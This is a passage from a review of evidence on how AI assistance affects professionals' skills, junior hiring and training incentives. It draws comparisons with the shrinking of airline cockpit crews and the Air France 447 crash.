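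*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) provides only weak evidence that AI harms skills, though it is often grouped with the negative results. In the study, 124 people solved logic puzzles by putting objects in order according to a set of clues. In the middle part of the session, some could spend a few points to have an AI reveal where one object belonged. No one could use AI in the first or last part. Between those two parts, people who never had access to AI improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute. Those who could get AI help for a few points improved by 1.32, but the difference passes only a lenient statistical test. In the last part, they were as accurate as the others but slower.

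Wu and colleagues also tried to predict how well people would do in the last part from how well they had done in the middle. They overestimated those who had asked for AI help and underestimated those who had not. An employer who judges employees by the work they produce with AI could make the same mistake, and not find out how much employees can do alone until the AI fails.

### Asking for explanations or asking for answers

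The experiments conflict less when participants are grouped by what they asked the AI to do. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, about half of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and about a third had it do the work for them. Those who handed over the work seemed to gain most at first, with essays about half a standard deviation better, but that advantage had vanished a week later, when they had to write without AI. Students who had asked for explanations kept more of their gain on the knowledge test.

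The students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. An experiment that Fan describes provides stronger evidence. Bastani and colleagues randomly gave about a thousand high-school students different versions of an AI mathematics tutor. Students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice than students who had no AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did even better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students who had no AI. Fan cautions that the experiment controlled which tutor students got but not how they used it, since a student can read hints passively or think hard about a finished answer.

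The experiments also gave participants different incentives. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told students to study as they would for a college assignment and based part of their pay on how well they did. Students with AI spent as long on the task as those without it, but shifted some of their time from writing to reading and searching. Most workplaces are more like the programmers' situation, since employers usually set deadlines and rarely test what anyone learned on the job.

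The results may also depend on what the tests measured. A clear explanation of gene editing can help a student answer questions about it, but reading how to fix a program is a poor substitute for fixing one. If so, AI will do more for the knowledge experts can state than for the skill of tracing faults, which both the pilots and the programmers did badly.

Newer tools may make the problem worse. The programmers had a chat assistant, and some had to think about the task to write a question. Shen and Tamkin expect larger skill losses with agents, which need less direction.

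### What might preserve the skill

The most obvious remedy is to make people work regularly without the machine. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly in every shift, or use a simulator if that would be unsafe, though she warned that nobody can simulate a fault they have not foreseen. Siddique suggests that doctors do some colonoscopies with the AI off.

The colonoscopy study is an awkward test of the idea that unaided practice preserves skill. In the three months after AI arrived, the Polish doctors did 648 procedures without it and 734 with it, so almost half of their work was unaided. Either that much practice failed to prevent a loss of skill, or they lost none and the study is no evidence that they needed the practice. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and they kept improving, but no comparison group used AI all the time.

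Practice also has to be of the right kind. The pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar faults and doesn't prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. (Airlines' own training rules have changed since then.)

As AI tools improve, experts give up more output when they practise without them. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and finishes one report an hour without AI. If AI lets her finish two an hour, working without it for four hours a week reduces her output from 80 reports to 76, or 5 per cent. If AI lets her finish ten an hour, the same four hours reduce her output from 400 to 364, or 9 per cent. Her employer also has less reason to pay for the practice if she may take her skill to a competitor.

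Another approach is to change how people use the AI. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practise arithmetic with fractions and then take a test without help. Most had an AI assistant that gave the full answer only if they asked for it. After each problem, some of them received a short message describing how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the full answer. People who received them scored 67 per cent on the test, compared with 62 per cent for those who had the assistant without the messages and 65 per cent for those who practised without AI.

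The messages therefore seem to have prevented a small loss rather than produced a gain. Even that is uncertain, because access to the assistant alone did not significantly lower scores, and the messages' effect on the test was barely statistically significant. Results from an hour of fractions also may not apply to a year of legal work.

Maier and colleagues also tried giving people ten points for a correct answer they had worked out themselves and only one if they had asked for the solution. People used the assistant less but did no better on the test. An employer who rewards staff just for using less AI might get the same result, because people may give up useful explanations along with finished answers.

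It may be more promising to have the person do the work and the AI criticise it. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. This arrangement leaves the person the part of the work that builds the skill, but it reverses the roles in the human-in-the-loop model and loses most of the time savings that model is meant to provide.

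Casner and colleagues also considered asking pilots to monitor the automation more actively, but they doubted whether people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails. Of all these remedies, tools that give hints instead of answers have the best evidence, but it comes from students, and a professional with a deadline can usually find another tool that will give the answer.

### When losing a skill does no harm

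Calculators are the standard example of a technology that causes a harmless loss of skill. Many adults who could once do long division on paper would now struggle with it, but few suffer for it, because a calculator is nearly always at hand and is so reliable that nobody needs to redo its arithmetic. Most remaining mistakes are typing errors, which a rough estimate usually reveals.

AI tools meet these conditions to different degrees. Availability is the easiest to quantify. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points. If regular use also lowers the detection rate by six points when the AI is off, a hospital finds adenomas in more patients overall than it would without AI, as long as it uses the AI in more than 43 per cent of procedures.

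Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, suggests that the doctors in earlier trials may already have become worse at working without AI, which would make the tool look better than it is. If so, AI might add only two points to what doctors could do before they had it, and a hospital would need to use it in more than 75 per cent of procedures for the gain to outweigh the loss. Either way, a hospital whose AI almost never fails can accept some loss of unaided skill, while one that has the tool only on some days may be better off without it.

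Reliability is a harder issue, because it determines whether anyone still needs the skill to check the output. In mathematics, a computer can now verify a long formal proof, so experts could stop reading such proofs line by line without much risk. An AI-written maintenance report has no such check, so the engineer who approves it has to draw on the knowledge she would have used to write it. The calculator example therefore gives little support to the human-in-the-loop model, because if experts can safely forget a skill once the machine no longer needs checking, employers have no reason to pay extra for that skill.

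Many jobs include some skills that people can safely lose and others that they still need. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz, partly because a programmer who forgets a command's exact form can look it up or ask an AI. They instead tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which a programmer needs to tell whether the AI's code is right. Airlines could likewise let pilots forget how to tune a radio beacon if aircraft no longer used them, but pilots would still need to know where the aircraft was if the map display failed.

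## Junior hiring, experienced workers and the training of new experts

A programmer has to be hired before she can learn on the job to trace faults. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI but have kept their experienced staff. This could mean that AI has made experience more valuable, that firms find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, or that something other than AI is responsible.

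### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), revised in August 2026 with data up to June, has the most detailed figures. It uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, on between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

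Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there are now 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a gap of 19 per cent, because 89 is 19 per cent less than 110. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. It measures how far employment in the exposed jobs has fallen behind the others, not the share of young people who lost their jobs.

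Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still rose by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent across all occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures monthly, finds the same split by age within single occupations. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen sharply, while the number over 35 has grown. But among home health aides, whose work AI can hardly do, the youngest group has grown fastest.

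The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. A firm that stops recruiting for any reason will soon have fewer 24-year-olds, but it will keep its 45-year-olds for years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that a general hiring slowdown explains everything, because they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which people can enter at any age. Still, the stable employment of experienced workers shows only that firms have kept them, not that AI has made them more valuable.

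### Book knowledge and experience

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge sooner than tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people write down and teach in courses, such as the rules of contract law. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, as when a lawyer senses which clause the other side will fight over. Language models learned from text, so they have a great deal of codified knowledge, which is also most of what a new graduate has to offer.

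To test this, they scored each occupation on codified knowledge, based mainly on the formal education it requires, and on tacit knowledge, based mainly on the work experience and on-the-job training it requires. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores. The first pattern is no longer statistically significant when they control for how many graduates each occupation employs, but the second still is. The evidence that experience protects workers is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI replaces codified knowledge.

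Data on how people use Anthropic's Claude give more direct support. Users in some occupations mostly hand whole tasks to the model, while those in others mostly work through tasks with it. For each standard deviation an occupation scored higher on handing over whole tasks, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The effect shrank steadily with age and almost disappeared for workers over 40. For these older workers, working through tasks with the model was associated with employment growth about two percentage points faster.

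### Little sign of a higher premium for experience

If AI were making experienced workers scarcer relative to demand, their pay should be rising faster than junior workers' pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far found little difference in base pay growth between age groups, or between occupations more and less exposed to AI.

Because changes in who is employed can distort these averages, they also looked at people who stayed with the same employer, and found base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for older recruits rose a little faster in exposed jobs, while for young recruits it had no clear relation to exposure. This is the only hint of a growing premium for experience, and it applies only to people who change jobs. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of senior pay in finance and technology.

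A study by Azar and colleagues, based on résumés and job advertisements, supports the same conclusion. It found that starting pay at firms exposed to AI fell almost as much for mid-level positions (5.9 per cent) as for junior ones (6.3 per cent).

Pay may be slow to adjust, in which case a premium could still appear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that AI may be removing both expert and inexpert tasks. In Autor and Thompson's model, those two changes would push pay in opposite directions. Under either explanation, experts can take some reassurance about their jobs from the American data up to mid-2026, but very little about their pay.

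### Other possible causes

Rising interest rates seem to explain little of the gap in young people's employment growth between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring, but they mostly affect industries such as construction, where AI exposure is low. Young people's employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference was 17.8 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. However, their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and may miss some of the effect on office work.

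Firms also hired too many office workers during the pandemic and later corrected this, which explains part of the decline but not the most recent part. Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the decline.

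Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) points out that the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Juniors are harder to supervise from a distance and learn less from colleagues they seldom meet, so a firm that allows remote work has a reason to prefer experienced workers.

One study used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Analysed separately, a difference of two standard deviations between occupations in either AI exposure or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the study analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had advertised remote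 or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired fewer juniors than firms with a similar mix of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different answer from their payroll data. Allowing for remote work reduces the difference they find only from about 18 points to 15. Remote work has probably hurt juniors, but it can't easily explain the slower growth they also find for young people in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a decline. The two teams may disagree because Lambert and Schindler identify juniors by their role and work history on online profiles, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues identify them by age.

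Of the alternatives to AI as an explanation, education is the hardest to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference halves to about 9 points, and in a second sample it is too small to tell from chance. Graduates who missed classes in the pandemic may be less employable for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. They treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the two ends of a range.

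### Weaker results elsewhere

The gap is also smaller in national data. In the ADP records, young people's employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was only 2 points. The two sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many of the experts in this debate work, the gap was 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey.

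Other studies have found little or no effect. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. This doesn't contradict the payroll data, because a law graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. The paper also cites Arntz and colleagues, who found somewhat lower employment in exposed jobs among Germans aged 20 to 29. After they allowed for remote work and the recession, which they consider the main cause, the remaining difference could be due to chance.

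*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of AI use among 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. It found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out one larger than 2 per cent. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported the same for early-career jobs. The work itself had changed, though. Employers had added tasks such as overseeing AI and fitting it into existing systems, and some people who used AI had moved to better-paid occupations.

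The Danish study has an advantage over the American ones because it measures who uses AI instead of inferring it from occupation. But its records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do tasks lasting hours. Timing may matter in America too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline in jobs exposed to AI becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes.

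AI has therefore probably reduced the hiring of young people in American office jobs, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. None of these studies can cleanly separate AI's effect from the effects of remote work and changes in education.

### What German managers expect

Between June and August 2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing, information technology, media and knowledge-intensive services. They asked each manager to imagine that the firm needed extra capacity for work that entry-level staff normally do. For a randomly chosen half, the work was standardised, such as maintaining data or answering routine enquiries. For the rest, it required professional judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations.

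Managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring a junior, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average for standardised work was 3.2, and complex work lowered it by 0.54 points, moving the typical manager from leaning slightly towards AI to leaning slightly towards the junior. The same kind of recruit looks more useful to managers when the work is harder, so being junior is not what makes a worker replaceable in their eyes.

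The same survey is evidence against the idea that AI raises demand for experienced people. Before reading the scenario, managers said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that expect to hire fewer | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| Firms that expect no effect | 63% | 65% |
| Firms that expect to hire more | 5.5% | 10.1% |

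Firms that expected to hire fewer experienced people outnumbered those that expected to hire more by about two and a half to one, the opposite of what Rost and Stephany had predicted. Experienced staff do better only compared with juniors.

Managers nevertheless rated the importance of having people review AI's work at 4.3 out of 5 even for standardised tasks, and slightly higher for complex ones. The two answers are compatible, because a firm can have its existing staff do the checking.

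These are forecasts about an imagined future, and they count firms rather than jobs, so hiring at a few fast-growing firms could outweigh small cuts at many others. Managers may also blame AI for cuts they would make anyway. Among firms whose revenue was falling and expected to fall further, 42 per cent expected AI to reduce junior hiring, compared with about 29 per cent of firms whose revenue was neither steadily falling nor steadily rising.

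### How juniors pay for their training

Firms have always had a reason not to train people. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that when a firm teaches skills that are useful everywhere, a competitor can hire the trained worker for a slightly higher salary without paying for the training. Becker's answer was that workers would pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages. But most beginners have little money, and no bank will accept future knowledge as security for a loan, so they do routine work in exchange for training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of law firms, which can bill a first-year associate's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour. This covers her salary and the cost of teaching her.

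If AI reviews contracts for almost nothing, a junior lawyer can no longer offer that work in exchange for training. Every law firm will still want experienced lawyers in ten years, but each would prefer to hire lawyers whom another firm has trained.

Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, worked out how such a bargain operates before AI. A trainee can leave at any time and take what she has learned with her. If the firm taught her everything at once, it would lose her, so it teaches her gradually and always leaves enough still to learn to make staying worthwhile. The firm's most profitable plan is to give her enough knowledge at the start to produce about 37 per cent (1/e) of what a fully trained person produces, and to let her earn the rest through work.

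For example, suppose a fully trained lawyer produces $272,000 a year beyond a basic salary, and the interest rate is 10 per cent, compounded continuously. The firm first teaches a trainee enough to produce $100,000. If she left at once, earning that much every year would be worth $1 million to her today. Staying for ten years on a basic salary and then earning $272,000 a year is also worth $1 million today, so she is just willing to stay. Meanwhile her output grows by 10 per cent a year, which offsets the interest rate, so each year of her work is worth $100,000 to the firm in today's money, and ten years are worth $1 million.

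*Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, adds a machine that does the simpler work. A trainee is then useful only once she knows enough to outperform the machine. Until that point she produces nothing worth paying for, so the firm has to teach her that much for free and has less knowledge left to sell her. But AI may also help trained lawyers produce more, which would make the remaining knowledge more valuable. The table applies a simplified version of the model to the same law firm.

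| Output of a trainee who just outperforms AI | Output when fully trained | Ratio | Length of training | Value of her work to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $272,000 | – | 10 years | $1,000,000 |
| $200,000 | $272,000 | 1.36 | 3.1 years | $615,000 |
| $250,000 | $272,000 | 1.09 | 10 months | $211,000 |
| $200,000 | $400,000 | 2 | 6.9 years | $1,386,000 |
| $200,000 | $544,000 | 2.72 | 10 years | $2,000,000 |

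In the second and third rows, AI gets better at simple work without helping experts. Training becomes shorter, but the firm gains less from it. If recruiting and teaching her costs $300,000, the firm still trains her in the second row but not in the third. In the last two rows, AI also makes experts more productive, and the firm gains more from training than before.

Garicano and Rayo call the figure in the third column the expertise leverage ratio. They prove that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI whenever the ratio is above e. Below that level, training can remain profitable, as the fourth row shows, but it isn't guaranteed to. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the outcome as a race between a floor and a ceiling. Nobody has measured the ratio for a real profession. The model also assumes that firms can control how fast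 trainees learn, which becomes less realistic if juniors can get good explanations from AI.

The shortage of experts would take years to appear, so a firm that stops training today would get no early warning of it. Suppose people work in a profession for 40 years, and the number of recruits each year falls permanently by a fifth. After ten years the profession is only 5 per cent smaller and has as many people with more than ten years' experience as before. After 20 years that experienced group is about 7 per cent smaller.

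### Proposed answers

Governments could pay for part of the training. In the third row of the table, the firm loses $89,000, so a slightly larger subsidy would persuade it to train the lawyer. Garicano cites Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. He also suggests that competitors could share the costs through industry-wide training programmes. Either approach would address the poaching problem directly, but he offers no evidence on how many experts these schemes produce. A subsidy can also pay for training that firms would have provided anyway.

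Trainees could instead agree to work for lower pay for some years after they qualify. This moves the cost onto them, and it works only if courts enforce the agreement, since a newly trained expert has a strong incentive to leave for a better offer.

Rayo prefers that universities bring students above the floor before firms hire them, by teaching general principles that help them direct AI and judge its output. But if Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right, AI first replaces the knowledge that universities teach best. Some employers already seem to expect more of beginners, which saves them the cost of training but leaves it to somebody else. Rost and Stephany cite research by Westby and colleagues, who found that junior software vacancies declined relative to senior ones after ChatGPT appeared, and that the remaining junior jobs required more experience and problem-solving.

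Firms could also keep some simple work for learners even when AI could do it faster. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) describes a software team that gives juniors small, clear tasks first, then larger ones that require them to define the problem and consult senior colleagues themselves. The managers in Rost and Stephany's survey might accept the second stage, since they were more willing to hire juniors for complex work. The first stage is harder to justify to a firm that counts only this year's output. One team's example also can't show whether juniors trained this way become better experts.

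Bringing juniors into the office has better evidence behind it, although it was not designed as a response to AI. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18 per cent more feedback on their code, and younger and newer staff gained the most. In another study they cite, new employees of a fully remote company who were first trained in person were later more productive and less likely to leave. Working in person makes each year of training more effective, whether AI or remote work caused the fall in hiring, but it helps only the juniors whom firms still hire.

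## Airline pilots after cockpit automation

The payroll data on junior hiring cover less than four years of AI. Airlines have been automating expert work for far longer, and the modern cockpit may be the best-known case of the human-in-the-loop model. Machines do most of the flying, while two well-paid pilots supervise them and take over when something fails. But the crew used to be larger. In the 1940s, a big airliner crossing an ocean could also need a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer.

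### How the crew shrank

| Post | Main work | What took over | When airlines dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Exchanging messages in Morse code | Voice radio that pilots could use themselves | Mostly the 1940s and 1950s |
| Navigator | Working out the aircraft's position from stars and radio signals | Doppler radar and Loran, later inertial navigation | Mostly the 1960s and 1970s |
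| Flight engineer | Watching the engines, fuel and electrical systems | Automatic monitoring and simpler controls | Mostly the 1980s to the 2000s |

Airline cockpit crews grew larger before they began to shrink. In 1931 most American airliners carried a single pilot, according to the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). As aircraft got bigger, crews came to include more specialists, and in 1948 the government began to require a flight engineer on every airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds.

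Navigators at Trans World Airlines (TWA) lost their work one route at a time, according to the *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (Wallen, Scheiber and Stein, 1961). President Kennedy had appointed the board to investigate the navigators' dispute with the airline. In 1953 TWA stopped using navigators between Paris and Rome because ground radio beacons now let pilots find their own way. The navigators went on strike, but the settlement recognised TWA's right to fly without them. By 1958 they had lost many of the other overland routes and worked mainly on the North Atlantic.

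Jets then made navigators' main skill, fixing the aircraft's position from the stars, less useful. A jet flying west in daylight roughly kept pace with the sun, so the navigator had only the sun to measure. TWA began testing Doppler radar, which measures an aircraft's speed and drift over the ground, together with Loran, a long-range radio navigation system. Pilots could operate both from their seats. The navigators' union objected that this only moved their work to the pilots, but even if it was right, the objection did not help the navigators, because TWA already had pilots on board.

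TWA had 57 navigators, all with at least 11 years' service. By the company's figures, 14 months' pay for the longest-serving navigators averaged $18,075, or about $15,500 a year. Wallen and colleagues thought the navigators had worse prospects than flight engineers who lost their jobs, because an engineer still had a skill that an employer might pay for. The board recommended severance pay of up to $25,000 for each navigator and a company fund to retrain them for other work.

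### The dispute over the third seat

Flight engineers faced a different threat, because jets still needed their work but pilots wanted to do it. In 1958 Time magazine called this the airlines' main labour fight. Pilots then earned $4,800 to $22,000 a year, and engineers $4,800 to $12,000. Time reported that engineers at Eastern Air Lines won a 38-day strike against a rule requiring them to train as pilots. Eastern also agreed to put a third pilot in its new DC-8 jets, which would then have a cockpit crew of four although they needed only three.

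In January 1961 federal mediators ruled that pilots and engineers at United Airlines formed a single bargaining group, which threatened the engineers' separate union. Engineers at seven airlines went on strike the next month. A second *Report to the President by the Emergency Board*, from another presidential board (Hill, Begley and Sempliner, 1962), describes the outcome. By then all sides agreed that a crew of three was enough, but they disagreed over who should leave. A presidential commission proposed giving existing engineers first claim on the third seat and having airlines fill later vacancies with qualified pilots.

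The pilots also tried to protect jobs by getting more of their time on duty counted as flying time. The change would have given them more rest. The *PEB 142 Report* noted that it would also have forced TWA to employ more pilots and softened the effect of lay-offs.

The flight engineers' trade then died out slowly. A press report reposted as *The last of the passenger service Professional FE's* found fewer than 100 career engineers at Delta in the early 2000s, most of them past retirement age. American had three, aged 70, 75 and 75. Pilots had to retire at 60, but engineers could work as long as they passed their medical exams and the airline had a job for them.

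Long before that, manufacturers had built jets that needed no flight engineer. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule and approved the DC-9 for two pilots, and the Boeing 737 followed in 1967. Yet United flew its 737s with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. A federal arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly its 737s with two from 1971, because it flew in good weather and light traffic. The technology made a smaller crew possible, but contracts and arbitrators decided when each airline could use one.

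The pilots' union's last major fight for a third cockpit crew member was over the DC-9-80. The union called off a walkout in March 1981 in return for a presidential inquiry, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported. It argued that a third person could watch for other aircraft and relieve overloaded pilots. Airlines replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others. McLucas and colleagues, who led the inquiry, concluded that a third crew member would not make the aircraft safer. Jets with two-person crews had made 42 per cent of scheduled passenger departures in 1980, a year without a fatal accident on the main American airlines. Pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

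By 1990 Boeing sold only the version of its largest jet, the 747, with a two-person cockpit, according to Australian Aviation's *Newsdesk* (1990). The change also eliminated a first job for new pilots. Once airlines had filled the engineer's seat with pilots, a recruit could start there and watch two experienced colleagues at work. Airlines now had to find copilots who had gained their experience elsewhere, usually in the armed forces or at a smaller airline.

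### Pilot numbers and pay

Cutting the crew from three people to two removes a third of the cockpit jobs on each flight, so airlines have to fly 50% more to restore them. Air travel grew by more than that, from about 297 million passengers on American airlines in 1980 to about 666 million in 2000. The number of pilots rose even as flight engineers disappeared. About 70,000 people held the FAA's highest grade of pilot's licence in 1980, compared with 142,000 in 2000 and about 174,000 in 2023. These figures count licences rather than jobs, and part of the later rise reflects a 2013 rule that copilots must hold one too.

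Pay has changed much less steadily. The table uses the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' median for airline pilots, a group that includes copilots and the few remaining flight engineers.

| Year | Median annual pay | In 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $110,940 | about $202,000 |
| 2012 | $114,200 | about $156,000 |
| 2024 | $226,600 | about $227,000 |

After inflation, pilots' median pay fell by about 23 per cent in 12 years and then rose by about 45 per cent in the next 12. Nearly all airliners had two pilots throughout, so changes in crew size can't explain the fall or the rise. After the attacks of September 2001, several large airlines went bankrupt and used the proceedings to cut pay. Smaller regional airlines, which paid much less, also took over more of the flying, and this lowered the median even where nobody took a pay cut. During the pandemic, airlines encouraged thousands of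 pilots to retire early. Passengers then came back faster than expected, and the unions won large pay rises in 2023.

The effect of losing the third seat is harder to isolate because the change came just after deregulation. In 1978 Congress let airlines choose their own fares and routes. Cheaper tickets brought more passengers and so more work for pilots, but new airlines with lower wages put pressure on the old ones. In 1983 American Airlines won a contract that paid newly hired pilots much less than existing ones for the same work. Automation may have contributed to such concessions by making crews smaller, but fare competition alone could have produced them.

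Unions and entry rules also affect what a pilot's skill is worth. Pay at large airlines depends mostly on seniority and the size of the aircraft, and pilots who move to a competitor usually start again at the bottom of the seniority list. A captain's wage is therefore a poor measure of the captain's skill in an emergency.

The United States made it harder to become an airline pilot after a 2009 crash near Buffalo, in which the captain responded wrongly to a stall and 50 people died. Since 2013, most new copilots there have needed 1,500 hours of flying, while European airlines can hire people with a few hundred. Both pilots in the Buffalo crash had more than 1,500 hours, so the rule would not have kept them out. But it limits the supply of new pilots, which helps those who already have the hours, regardless of what the autopilot can do.

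### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in charge. French investigators later reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders.

1. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic control of engine power soon followed. The flight computers also switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.
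2. One copilot took control and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to almost 38,000 feet and lost speed. If he had kept roughly the same angle and engine power as before, it would have flown on.
3. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began to sound, and it continued for 54 seconds. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he mostly kept pulling back. The airspeed readings were correct again within about a minute of failing.
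4. The captain returned after about a minute and a half. By then the aircraft was falling at some 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up.
5. The measured speed was now so low that the computers rejected the readings and the warning stopped. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to cause the problem.
6. The aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected. Everyone on board died.

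The copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. They had hardly used the controls until the readings failed, and then they had to fly the aircraft and work out what was wrong at the same time. Most of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator also flew on into a stall warning when every airspeed reading was false. But the French investigators examined more than a dozen earlier cases in which similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and all of those crews kept control.

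One crash is also weak evidence about whether automation has made flying safer overall. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimate that a passenger's risk of death fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Automation contributed, along with more reliable engines, collision warnings, and better weather information and training. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, but any harm from pilots' lost skill has been far too small to cancel the gains.

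The loss of manual flying skill may still matter in the accidents that remain. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025), who works for VietJet Air, examined 73 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which crews lost control in flight. In 41 of them, the official reports cited weak manual flying, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control inputs. The share was highest in cruise, at 12 of 18 cases. These figures don't show that automation caused the errors, since pilots also made such mistakes before cockpits had much automation.

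### What regulators asked for

In 2013 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines include manual flying in every pilot's regular training and encourage it on ordinary flights. The FAA gave similar advice that year, and in 2017 it urged airlines to let pilots switch off the autopilot whenever conditions were safe. According to Leonidov, since 2019 both agencies have also required training in preventing and recovering from upsets, such as a stall or a steep unintended bank.

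Most of the advice on everyday practice is voluntary. Pilots must pass regular simulator checks, but Leonidov points out that no rule requires them to fly by hand at set intervals between checks. The checks also tend to test manual flying only briefly, as part of a larger exercise.

The advice may also target the skill less likely to fade. A pilot who hand-flies an approach in clear weather practises steering, which the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had mostly kept, but not navigation or fault-finding. Upset training comes closer to teaching the skills the Air France crew lacked, especially if the fault is a surprise.

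### The proposal for one pilot in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Airlines now carry extra pilots on long flights so that crew members can take turns resting, and the proposal could reduce how many they need. According to EASA, EU rules currently require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

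*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) presents the results of a study for EASA on extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), which are proposed for the cruise, and single-pilot operations (SiPOs), in which one pilot would fly the whole trip. The study combined earlier research with a large survey of pilots and two sets of experiments in Airbus simulators. In the experiments, one pilot left the cockpit for two and a half hours, including the time to wake up and get a briefing.

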